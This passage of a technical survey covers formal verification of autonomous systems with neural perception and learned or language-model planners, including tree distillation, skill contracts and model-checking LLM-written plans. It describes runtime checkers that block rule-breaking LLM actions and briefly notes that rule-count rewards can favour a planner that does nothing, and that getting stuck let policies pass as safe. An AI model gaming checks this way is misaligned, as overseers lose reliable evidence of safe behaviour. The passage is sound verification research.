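Part of the clustering has causes that engineers can name. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted the TaxiNet images by brightness. The network estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate confusion matrix for each condition and combined the conditions into sequences, with 20 steps in each period. These are the worst-case risks of breaking a limit if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

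| First period, second period | Risk |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One confusion matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

The method combines periods by summarising each one as the probability of failing from each starting state and the probability of ending in each safe state. The risk over two periods is the risk in the first, plus the risk in the second from each safe state, weighted by the probability that the first ends there. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, and after that, calculating the risk for any sequence of periods takes almost no extra time.

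If nobody knows the sequence in advance, Watson and colleagues use a rule that works like an invariant. Suppose some condition on the starting probabilities guarantees that each period fails with a probability of at most ε, and that the condition still holds among the runs that haven't failed. Then k periods, in any order, fail with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In the paper's example, two safe states fail with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the condition is that neither has more than a 70% chance of being the starting state. The worst case is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which doesn't match its own numbers.) The condition still holds after each period, so three periods fail at most 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43% of the time.

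For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 1%, so the risk over ten periods is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of light and dark, ε is 30.6%, and the ten-period bound is 97%, which is too high to be useful.

The bounds can also be loose. In a second case study, a simulated model car uses laser range readings and a small network to drive around a track. The computed risk over four right turns is 6.9%, but the general rule for tracks made of right turns and straights gives only an upper bound of 43%. The risk over four left turns is 33.8%, so designers can at least see where to improve the network. The analysis assumes that the car always correctly identifies the kind of segment it is on. Watson and colleagues advise treating the risk figures with caution because the models of the aircraft and the car are so coarse.

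### Errors that cluster and conditions that change

Splitting by lighting removes only the clustering that somebody thought to label. Within "dark", the model still treats errors as independent.

A more general remedy is to treat each whole trip as one measurement. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method. In the simplest version, an engineer records the largest perception error on each of 99 trips and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next trip comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that its largest error is no bigger than the 95th number on the list. This holds however the errors cluster within a trip. Reachability analysis can then use that number as a hard limit on the error, and its conclusion is true with at least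 95% probability.

An alternative is to bound the error at each step separately and add up the chances of failure. This is also valid for clustered errors, but over 50 steps each bound has to hold with 99.9% probability to give 95% overall, which makes the bounds very wide. A single bound for the whole trip can also be too wide, because errors vary with the situation, such as when a camera image blurs at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore compute different bounds for different regions of the state space. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method that varies the bounds over time.

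None of this helps if the next trip takes place in different conditions, such as the first snow of the year. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) handle such changes by giving each error probability a range instead of a single value. They use PRISM to compute the risk for the worst values in those ranges. Before using the system somewhere new, they collect data there and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to fall inside the old ranges. They can then state how confident they are that the model still applies and, if it does, the minimum probability that the system succeeds.

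In a test with a simulated vehicle driving to a target, the confidence was 65% to 78% for four data sets collected under the original conditions and zero for ten collected under changed ones. But the changes were drastic, cutting the vehicle's success rate from 100% to about 50% at best. The researchers left out milder changes because they could not be sure whether the old model still covered them. The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so up to half of the states may fit the model less well than it suggests. Someone must also collect the new data first, so the method doesn't help when conditions change during a trip, such as when fog sets in.

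The TaxiNet monitor handles a sudden change better because its guarantee doesn't rely on assumptions about error rates. In fog it would stop the aircraft more often. Mitra and colleagues describe another option, which is to narrow the range of permitted conditions until the perception contract holds. Researchers have used this method to find the ranges of daylight and sun angle in which a vision-based landing system is safe.

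### Planners with no predicate to check

All these methods split the system at the point where the network outputs an estimate. An end-to-end planner uses one network to turn camera images into driving commands, so it has no such point. The network may represent a stop sign ahead somewhere inside, but it doesn't pass that information from one component to another as a separate signal.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second network to supply the missing predicate. In its example, the first network takes pictures from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The researchers train the second only to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes "whenever the second network detects a stop sign, the first outputs 'decelerate'", which a network verifier can in principle check for every possible image.

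The proof then covers only the images in which the second network detects a stop sign. If that network misses signs partly covered by snow, the driving network may ignore them too and still pass. This is especially likely if both networks learned from the same pictures. The paper suggests that regulators could supply reference networks, which would at least stop developers from testing their systems against networks they built themselves. The verifier also has to analyse two image networks at once, and analysing one is already hard.

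The confusion-matrix method could also be adapted. Watson and colleagues allow the network to output something other than a state estimate, so the matrix's columns could be driving commands. PRISM could then compute the risk for an end-to-end planner that chooses among a few commands and has no memory. But the model would include the planner's decisions only as measured frequencies, so this would not verify the decision logic.

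## Can a planner be rewritten or trained so that it is easier to check?

The methods described so far take the planner as given, but engineers can also change it to make it easier to check. They can train a network as usual and then copy its behaviour into a simpler form, such as a decision tree, or they can design the training to produce a planner that a checker can handle.

### Copying a network into a tree

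A decision tree makes a choice through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which usually compares one input with a threshold. The toy cruise control from the first section accelerates exactly when g − 2c is greater than 1, where g is the gap in tens of metres and c is the closing speed in metres per second. For closing speeds from 0 to 3, a small tree could approximate it like this:

- If c is at most 1, accelerate if g is more than 3, otherwise brake.
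- If c is more than 1 but at most 2, accelerate if g is more than 5, otherwise brake.
- If c is more than 2, accelerate if g is more than 7, otherwise brake.

This tree is more cautious than the network. It never accelerates where the network would brake, but at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of zero, it brakes while the network accelerates. Narrower speed bands would make the tree match the network more closely, but no finite tree of this kind can match a slanted boundary exactly. If g − 2c is added as an input, a single test is enough.

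A decision tree, like the satellite's agent but unlike a network, has a finite list of predicates that settles every decision. The tree here uses five, such as "c is at most 1" and "g is more than 3". Each path through the tree becomes a rule with a guard and an action, and a program can write these rules in a model checker's input language. A tree with 1,000 endpoints gives 1,000 rules, whereas a network with 1,000 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns.

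Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method for growing such trees, called VIPER:

1. Run the current tree (in the first round, the network) and record the states it gets into.
2. Ask the network what it would do in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds, and draw a sample that favours states where a wrong action would be costly.
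4. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The first step matters because a tree trained only on the network's runs never learns to recover from its own mistakes. The third step keeps the tree small. On an empty road, accelerating and braking are both harmless, so the tree doesn't need any tests to copy the network's choice between them. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

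Bastani and colleagues compared the trees with the original networks and checked some of them with a solver:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Score of tree and network | What the solver proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 | After a repair, the tree never loses |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear model of the motion |
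| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 | Near each of five sampled states, the decision stays the same |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing reported |

The simplified Pong proof covers unlimited time because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again. The solver handled the decisions and the motion in one formula, which was feasible because the ball travels in straight lines. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

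The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it might make others, which they had no way of finding. A proof or counterexample for the tree therefore does not carry over to the network.

They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top and then ran the solver again. This is much easier than retraining a network. (Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.)

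People may not be able to read the result, though. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's deeper trees are too large for a person to work through. They are also larger than they need to be, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

As an alternative to trees, Putrich and colleagues use a network in which each node is a logical formula over the layer below. They found that such networks are often competitive with ordinary ones and are much faster to verify.

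### Drones that learn to talk

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) added a translation to the model checker PRISM and applied it to drones that learn to send each other messages. Three, five or seven drones move around a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. Each drone can send one of 128 messages, whose meanings emerge during training.

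The method has four stages:

1. Compute up to 50 features from a drone's raw inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range.
2. Train a tree for each drone on 100,000 recorded decisions.
3. Translate the trees into PRISM rules. The tests have to use whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
4. Check the drones in pairs and combine the results.

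With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions held out from training. Without the hand-designed features, they agreed on 78.2%. Each tree has about 1,800 tests. Checking the 18 properties in PRISM took 52 minutes, and 16 of them held, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

### What 97.9% agreement is worth

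A tree that disagrees with the network on 2.1% of decisions sounds like a close copy. But if the disagreements are independent, the chance that the two agree on 100 decisions in a row is

0.979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

Over a full run of 200 steps, it is 1.4% for a single drone. After the first disagreement, the network may be in a state that the tree would never have reached, where the proof about the tree doesn't apply.

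Real disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of them occur when a drone has at least three others in range, so whole runs probably match more often than this calculation suggests. Only 7% occur when another drone is within two squares, and many may be harmless. These are good reasons to expect the network to be about as safe as the tree, but they don't prove it.

Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that would extend the proof from the tree to the network. The network's risk is at most the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. For the drones, that is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the bound under the 1% limit, the tree and the network could disagree only about once in 29,000 decisions, even if we count just one drone.

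They therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of them, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the networks meet the 1% limit in the simulator, but it comes from ordinary testing and doesn't depend on the tree. For all six properties they compared, the PRISM result differs from the simulation result by more than the margin of error, so the model and the networks measurably differ.

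### What PRISM actually checked

The PRISM model in turn differs from the trees, because at each endpoint of a tree it sometimes picks a random action instead of the tree's action. It does this more often where the network's recorded decisions were mixed. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that this makes the model an over-approximation. Removing the randomness lowers the collision risk only from 0.3% to 0.25%.

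Checking the drones in pairs leaves a bigger gap, because how a pair behaves depends on the drones around it, and the model estimates those drones' behaviour from frequencies measured in 1,000 simulated runs. An assume-guarantee proof would need a guarantee about that behaviour. Summing over pairs is itself valid. A collision involves two drones, so the chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, whether or not the pairs are independent, and five drones make only ten pairs.

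Farooq and Iqbal argue that errors in these estimates can't matter much. They allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair and say that this leaves the total well below the 1% limit. But across the 21 pairs among seven drones, the errors could add up to 1.68 points, which already exceeds the limit.

Two of the other results also seem to conflict. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%, and the paper counts it as satisfied. But PRISM calculated a probability of 43.8% for another property, that the drones capture all the targets within 200 steps. These appear to be the same event, because there are only three targets and every run ends by step 200.

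### Flying the tree instead

Disagreement between the trees and the networks is no longer a problem if the decision trees control the drones and the networks are used only for training. A proof about the tree then applies to the software that makes the decisions. The neighbours still have to be modelled, but PRISM could handle a whole team of three drones in one model, which gave a collision risk of 0.10%. That is the closest this work comes to a proof about a complete system, though the system is still a grid with no wind, inertia or sensor errors.

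The trees perform somewhat worse than the networks. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of simulated runs, compared with 43.8% for the PRISM model of the trees. On Bastani and colleagues' running robot, the tree scored 4% less than the network. Many operators would accept a loss of that size to get a proof. Trees would compare less well for a planner that works from camera images, because each input to a tree needs to be meaningful on its own. Even for Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the pixels.

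Design choices made before training also affect how well a tree can copy the network. Farooq and Iqbal tried two other designs in which the drones send lists of real numbers instead of choosing from 128 messages. These teams did their task almost as well, but their trees agreed with the networks only 85% to 86% of the time, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. Keeping the messages discrete therefore made the planner easier to check, with no obvious drawback.

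### Giving each skill a contract

Another decision before training is how to divide the task. A robot that has to cross a building could learn one policy for the whole trip, or a separate skill for each room. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) give each skill a contract with four parts: a set of states where the skill may start, a set where it should end, a time limit, and a minimum probability of success that it must achieve from every starting state.

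A small high-level model then treats each skill as a single action that either succeeds or fails. The only requirement is that every state where one skill can end lies in the starting set of the next. Suppose the first skill succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and the second with probability at least 0.8 from any state in its starting set. The second bound holds wherever the first skill ends, so both skills succeed with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

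This again separates decisions from motion, with the end of each skill as the interface. The high-level model is finite and small, so standard tools can find the best plan and calculate its probability of success. Engineers can retrain one skill without changing the others, as long as the new version still meets its contract. Multiplying the skills' success probabilities doesn't require failures to be independent, because each contract holds whatever happened earlier. But anything that persists from one skill to the next, such as a worn wheel, must be included in the state.

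Multiplying probabilities is unforgiving for long plans:

| Success of each skill | 5 skills | 20 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Neary and colleagues' software works in the other direction, starting from the probability required for the whole task and calculating what each skill has to achieve. In their main example, a robot has to get through a labyrinth, where some rooms contain lava, with a probability of at least 95%. Every move has a 10% chance of going wrong. The shortest route uses four skills and passes through the lava rooms, so the software trained those skills first. After 500,000 training steps, the skill for the top lava room still succeeded only 88% of the time, which ruled out 95% for the whole route even if the other three were perfect. The software then switched to a longer route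 that avoids the lava and needs five skills, and required 99% from each, which is just enough for the whole route (0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%).

The same thing happened when the robot could see only a small colour image of its surroundings. The contracts refer to the robot's position, not its camera image, so nobody had to define lava in pixels. The method does assume that the robot gets a reliable signal when it has finished a skill.

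### Measured and proved probabilities

The weak point is how the probabilities are estimated. Neary and colleagues calculated each one from 300 test runs with randomly chosen starting states. If 297 of 300 runs succeed, the measured rate is 99%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as about 97.4%. For a route that uses five such skills, the guarantee then falls from 95% to about 88%. The test runs also measure an average over the starting states, whereas the contract has to hold for the worst one. A skill that always works from nine-tenths of its starting states and never from the rest would score 90%, but its contract could guarantee only a 0% chance of success.

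Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, prove the probabilities instead. Each skill comes with a second neural network, which acts as a certificate by giving every state a number. The number must be:

- at most 1 wherever the skill can start
- at least some limit λ in every unsafe state
- never negative, and expected to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the robot reaches its target or the number exceeds λ.

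A gambler who starts with one coin and plays a game that loses money on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten coins. By the same reasoning, if λ is 10, the robot has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The number can't keep falling forever, so the robot reaches its target with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee covers every starting state and has no time limit. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea, and the 2023 paper tightens the bound. In the 2023 paper's example with λ = 100, the guaranteed probability rises from 99% to 99.87%.

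The test case was a robot that crosses a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movements. With one policy for the whole trip, the method couldn't prove anything. Split into skills, it found a route with three proved steps:

0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 33%

A guarantee of 33% is far too low for a real robot. The true figure is probably much higher, since none of the runs the paper plots for these three skills hits a wall. The state has only two numbers, and the researchers allowed up to four hours for each skill. The gap between this guarantee and Neary and colleagues' 95% shows how much harder it is to prove a probability than to measure one, although the two papers use different mazes. According to Žikelić and colleagues, Ivanov and colleagues had already verified combinations of learned skills in 2021, but only for motion without randomness.

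### Training with the checker in the loop

A certificate or a contract tells the training process what to aim for. The checker itself can also supply the feedback.

Trainify, a framework from 2022, makes a network easier to check by dividing the state space into boxes and giving the network only the box the system is in. The network therefore picks the same action everywhere in a box, so the checker only has to run it once per box and doesn't have to analyse its weights. If the checker finds a possible violation, Trainify splits the boxes and continues training. Large boxes force the network to act alike in situations that may call for different actions, while small ones bring back state explosion. Bak and Tran suggested rounding the state in a similar way for ACAS Xu, but for networks that already existed, whereas Trainify trains the network with the rounding in place.

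Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, keep the exact state and train the network so that reachability analysis gives tight answers. Their aim is to prove that a vehicle stays safe for its first K steps. The training has K phases:

1. In phase k, a verifier computes a box containing every state the vehicle could be in after k steps, for each small part of the starting region.
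2. If a box overlaps an unsafe region, the size of the overlap becomes a penalty in training.
3. The software stores the parts of the starting region that came close to danger and keeps training on them, so that later phases don't undo earlier ones.

For example, suppose positions between 5 and 6 are unsafe and the verifier's box runs from 3 to 5.2. The penalty is (5.2 − 5) × (6 − 3) = 0.6, and it drops to zero once the upper end of the box falls to 5. The penalty is the same whether the vehicle could really reach 5.2 or the verifier was merely imprecise. Unlike ordinary training, training with this penalty pushes the network towards behaviour that is both safe and easy to analyse.

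Even after training, the proof may still fail for some parts of the starting region. Wu and colleagues keep the network for the parts where the proof works and train another network for the rest. The vehicle chooses its network according to where it starts. In five simulated driving and drone tasks, they could prove safety for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods could.

The proofs still cover only K steps, and they apply to a neural network that imitates the vehicle's motion. The method also does not separate decisions from motion, because the verifier analyses both networks together at every step. If the vehicle changes, all of the training and verification may have to start again.

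### Learning a plan for a quarry

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden separate planning from driving. Their test case, from the construction equipment maker Volvo CE, is a quarry where driverless wheel loaders dig up stone and driverless trucks carry it to the crushers. In *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, Gu describes a framework with two layers. The upper layer plans the mission by choosing routes and deciding which vehicle does which task and when. The lower layer covers the driving, including avoiding people and other obstacles that weren't in the plan.

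The group first used a model checker to find the plans, by searching a timed model of the quarry for a run that completes all the tasks. This failed for larger fleets because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. The next version learns the plan from random simulations of the quarry. It builds a table that scores each action in each situation, and every vehicle takes its highest-scoring action that doesn't conflict with the others.

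A model checker then examines the quarry again with the vehicles following the table. This search is much smaller than the original because the checker no longer has to consider every action the vehicles could take. In Gu's experiments, computing time rose linearly with the number of vehicles, but exponentially for the two methods without this combination.

The check is exhaustive even though the plan was learned by trial and error, so the model checker would reject a bad plan. This works because the learned planner is a table, which lets the checker look up each decision instead of reasoning about weights. Tables can get very large, but *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to shrink them. During the check, the tool marks every entry that the vehicles could use, and afterwards it deletes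 the rest. In the quarry, this cut some plans to as little as 0.05% of their original size without losing the properties proved.

The check on the lower layer is weaker because its model includes the vehicles' continuous motion and randomly appearing obstacles, which make it too complicated to search exhaustively. Gu instead used statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and estimates how often a property holds. In most cases the vehicles avoided every obstacle, but they failed when obstacles rushed straight at them.

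A failure like that can also undermine the plan. The proof assumes that each trip and task takes a time within some range, so it no longer covers a truck that waits too long for a pedestrian. Connecting the two layers in real time would let the planner respond to such a delay, but Gu leaves this to future work.

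## What can be checked when a language model writes the plan?

Gu's model checker could look up every decision in the quarry vehicles' table. A language model has no such table, because its input can be any text and it may answer the same request with different plans. Proving that it always writes safe plans would require verifying the network for every possible prompt. Nobody has done this for any language model, and the transformers in the 2026 verification competition had only two or three layers.

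Engineers can check each plan a language model writes before a machine carries it out. A plan is much easier to analyse than the model, since it usually consists of a few steps built from a fixed set of actions. The result covers only that plan, so engineers have to repeat the check for each new one.

### From text to a model checker

Yang, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, turned a pretrained model's text into a controller that software can verify. Later work by the same group at the University of Texas at Austin follows roughly these steps:

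1. People choose the predicates and actions that a plan may use, such as "car from left" and "turn right".
2. The language model writes a plan, either as numbered steps or as a short program.
3. A parser converts the plan into an automaton, in which each step is a state and each condition labels an arrow to another state.
4. The software combines the automaton with a model of the environment, so that each combined state records both the current step and what is true around the machine.
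5. A model checker searches all executions for a violation of each temporal-logic rule.
6. If it finds one, the counterexample goes back to a person or to the language model for a repair.

Here is a plan for turning right at a junction, simplified from an example that Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, obtained from the model Llama 2:

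1. Wait until no car is coming from the left.
2. Wait until no pedestrian is on the right.
3. Turn right.

The rule is

□(turn right → (no car from left ∧ no pedestrian on right))

Suppose both predicates can change at any moment. That gives four possible situations and three steps, so there are 12 combined states. The checker finds this execution:

| Moment | Step | Car from left | Pedestrian on right |
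|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No |

Each wait ends correctly, but a car arrives during the second one and the plan never checks the left again. Merging the three steps into "turn right at a moment when there is no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right" fixes this. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 wrote a plan with such a combined check, and the plan satisfied every rule. As printed, it also turns right whatever colour the traffic light is, so the rules apparently did not require the car to stop at a red light before turning.

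Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) found a similar mistake in a plan for fetching a backpack (*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*). The robot may ask someone for help only if a person and the backpack are both in the room. In the faulty plan, it asks one person after another without checking again that the backpack is there. If the first person picks up the backpack and answers "no", the robot asks the next person for help even though the backpack is gone.

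Their environment model over-approximates the surroundings by letting every predicate change at any moment, much like the random stand-ins used with AJPF, so state explosion is a problem here too. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that model checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and vocabularies larger.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

The checker can also help train the language model. In the 2023 experiments, Yang and colleagues had Llama 2 write several plans for each driving task and checked each plan against 15 traffic rules. They used about 3,000 pairs of plans to train the model to prefer the plan in each pair that satisfied more rules. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. In a driving simulator, plans written after the training also obeyed each of the five rules tested more often than plans written before it.

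An average of 90% means 13.5 out of 15 rules, so many plans may have broken at least one. Counting satisfied rules can also reward doing nothing, since a car that only ever stops would satisfy all five of the rules the paper gives as examples.

In the 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 plans that had passed every check. The probability of satisfying each of three driving rules rose by more than 50%, to nearly 100%. On two other robots with different rules, the improvement averaged 30%. However, on the driving tasks, putting a single worked example in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning.

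These methods need a formula for every rule. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tried to check plans against new rules without writing formulas for them. A language model classifies a plan as obeying or breaking a rule written in English, and a small network predicts whether that classification is correct. They trained the network on 400 plans that a model checker had already labelled. The final classifications matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time on driving tasks, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone.

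That is accurate enough for choosing training examples, and planners fine-tuned on those examples complied with the rules 10% to 20% more than planners fine-tuned in other ways. But a safety check that gets up to one verdict in ten wrong is a poor substitute for a proof. It is also slower than the model checker, taking about 2.5 seconds per verdict instead of less than 0.1.

### Does safety cost task success?

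Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), a separate group at Brown University, measured both in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. They tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in simulated homes, with one to five rules each. Some rules were only about rooms, such as "don't go to kitchen before bathroom", and others were about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. In the "safety chip" versions, software translated the rules into temporal logic, blocked any action that broke them and sent an explanation of the problem to GPT-4, which then tried again.

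| Version | Room rules: task success | Room rules: safe runs | Object rules: task success | Object rules: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, automatic translation | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, translation checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The design almost guarantees the 100% safety figures, because the software blocks every violation of the formulas and the simulator supplies the true value of every predicate. The 98% task completion rate is more informative, because the robot achieved it despite the blocking. Without the experts, mistranslated rules made some runs unsafe and prevented others from succeeding.

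On a real robot with up to ten rules per task, the safety chip again kept every run safe and completed 98% of tasks. Putting the rules in the prompt gave the same task success, but only 34% of runs were safe, and no run with more than five rules was. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably follow such lists better, so the chip would block fewer actions, but prompting still wouldn't prove that a model will follow the rules.

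In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a logic program outputs the reasons a household robot's plan is unsafe, and the language model repairs the plan. The robot took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of its goal conditions, the highest percentage among the methods compared.

The same idea works for software agents, which act by calling tools instead of moving a robot. In *Soteria* (2026), the program verifier Dafny checks that every tool call in a plan meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible execution follows the user's policies. The second check matters because getting stuck helped two 8-puzzle policies pass as safe. The method in *CaMeLoT* (2026) is closer to the robot methods. It converts an agent's Python plan into a finite-state machine and model-checks it before running any tool. If the check fails, it can use the counterexample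 to replan.

### When the formula doesn't match the rule

The safety-chip results depend on experts because a plan can satisfy a formula and still break the rule that somebody had in mind. Take "the robot must not enter the kitchen unless the stove is off". This could mean

□(enter kitchen → stove off)

so the stove must be off every time the robot enters. It could also mean

(¬enter kitchen) W (stove off)

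where p W q means that p stays true until q first becomes true, if it ever does. Under the second formula, the robot may enter at any time once the stove has been off for a moment, even if someone has turned it on again.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a real case of this kind from an aerospace system, in which a language model treated "unless" as a simple negation when the engineers meant "until a condition occurs". In tests on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, models were good at identifying the basic predicates but struggled to combine them correctly.

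A formula can be well-formed and still have the wrong meaning. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its outputs had the intended meaning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the meaning right about 15% of the time on the same test. More recent models do much better on at least some requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they had perfect or near-perfect scores on most of the benchmark after seeing only a few examples, but they kept failing on some requirements. One was that only the person who started a call may talk and that others may only listen, and the formulas often covered just one of these two rules.

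*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) links translation failure more consistently to deeply nested temporal operators and to the size of the automaton that the formula needs than to sentence length. Even a short rule can therefore be risky to translate, and the people checking translations should pay most attention to rules about order and repetition.

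People make mistakes in formulas too. One rule in the 2024 driving experiments is probably meant to prevent the robot from stopping for no reason. As printed, it forbids stopping when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car, so a robot that stopped properly at an empty junction would fail the check. The rule may be a misprint, but a model checker would still apply it as written.

Another design uses the language model only as a translator. In the system described in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), the language model converts an instruction into temporal logic, and a planning algorithm constructs behaviour that satisfies the formula, so there is no independently written plan to check. The behaviour can still be wrong if the translation is wrong, phrases are matched to the wrong real objects, or the model of what each action does is inaccurate.

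### Joining and replacing plans

Checking a long plan is easier if its parts can be checked separately. By a theorem from Yang and colleagues, if two plans each satisfy a safety rule and the step from one to the other doesn't break the rule, then the joined plan satisfies it too. The theorem applies to their driving rules, which only relate one moment to the next, such as "if there is a pedestrian now, don't command any speed at the next step".

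The theorem fails for rules that depend on a longer history. One of the safety-chip rules allows at most three visits to a hallway. Suppose two plans each visit the hallway twice, and both start and end in other rooms. Each plan satisfies the rule, and the step between them adds no visit, but the joined plan makes four visits. The proof does not account for this because it checks the second plan as if nothing had happened before it.

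Contracts can solve the problem. *Soteria* treats each sub-plan as a single action with a precondition and a postcondition, and such a contract could include the number of visits so far. Replanning starts a new plan in the middle of a task, so the checker also needs a record of what the robot has already done and which obligations remain from the old plan.

Replanning also takes time, and nobody can check a plan in advance if it depends on what the robot has just encountered. Simple checks are fast enough. *SAGE* (2026) describes a rule-based check of each action's preconditions that takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan and can run on a robot's own computer. The check blocked 206 unsafe actions and raised the share of steps that succeeded in a simulator by about 11 percentage points compared with an unchecked planner. However, it is much less thorough than searching every execution.

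The language model is likely to be the slow part. *RepV* needed 2.5 seconds to judge a plan, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 75 metres, and writing a new plan takes more time. The cruise control discussed earlier had to react within half a second. A language model could choose routes or manoeuvres above such a controller, but something else has to keep the car safe while it waits for a valid plan, and that safeguard needs its own proof.

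### Can the machine carry out the plan?

The proof about turning right assumes that the car turns when the plan commands it to. Yang and colleagues state that their whole method assumes every action succeeds and leads to the state that the model predicts. The free environment model in the 2024 work doesn't predict the effects of actions, but then it can't be used to prove that the robot ever finishes its task, because a pedestrian might block the way forever.

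Some recent systems add a second check for the motion, often using rules written in *signal temporal logic*. These rules can cover continuous quantities and deadlines, such as "reach the dock within 20 seconds and stay below 1 metre per second". In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), software first looks for contradictions between the plan and these rules, then tries to construct controllers that can execute the plan. If that fails, the language model receives a diagnosis and revises the plan. In experiments, the early check and the revisions complemented each other, so more plans were executed successfully, and the revisions were more effective when the diagnoses were more informative. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a similar division for a wheeled robot, in which one program validates the symbolic plan, another checks the waypoints of each movement against motion rules,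 and a monitor tracks the robot as it drives.

This restores the split between decisions and motion, with each action as the interface. But checking waypoints is weaker than a proof about the motion, because between waypoints the robot can skid or leave the path. For the guarantee to hold, someone has to show that the controllers keep the robot close enough to the planned path.

Even a feasible movement may not achieve its purpose. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), software checks that a robot arm can make the motion the language model proposes. The language model then compares new camera images with the intended result and decides whether the task is complete. The value of a predicate such as "the cup is on the shelf" therefore again comes from a neural network, with all the perception problems described earlier.

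### When the model writes the decision code once

If a language model instead writes the decision layer once and people then install that code, the model is not part of the running system, so its size and unpredictability don't matter. Engineers can check the code for every input, as Dennis and colleagues did with the hand-written satellite program, and a bug is no harder to find if a language model wrote it.

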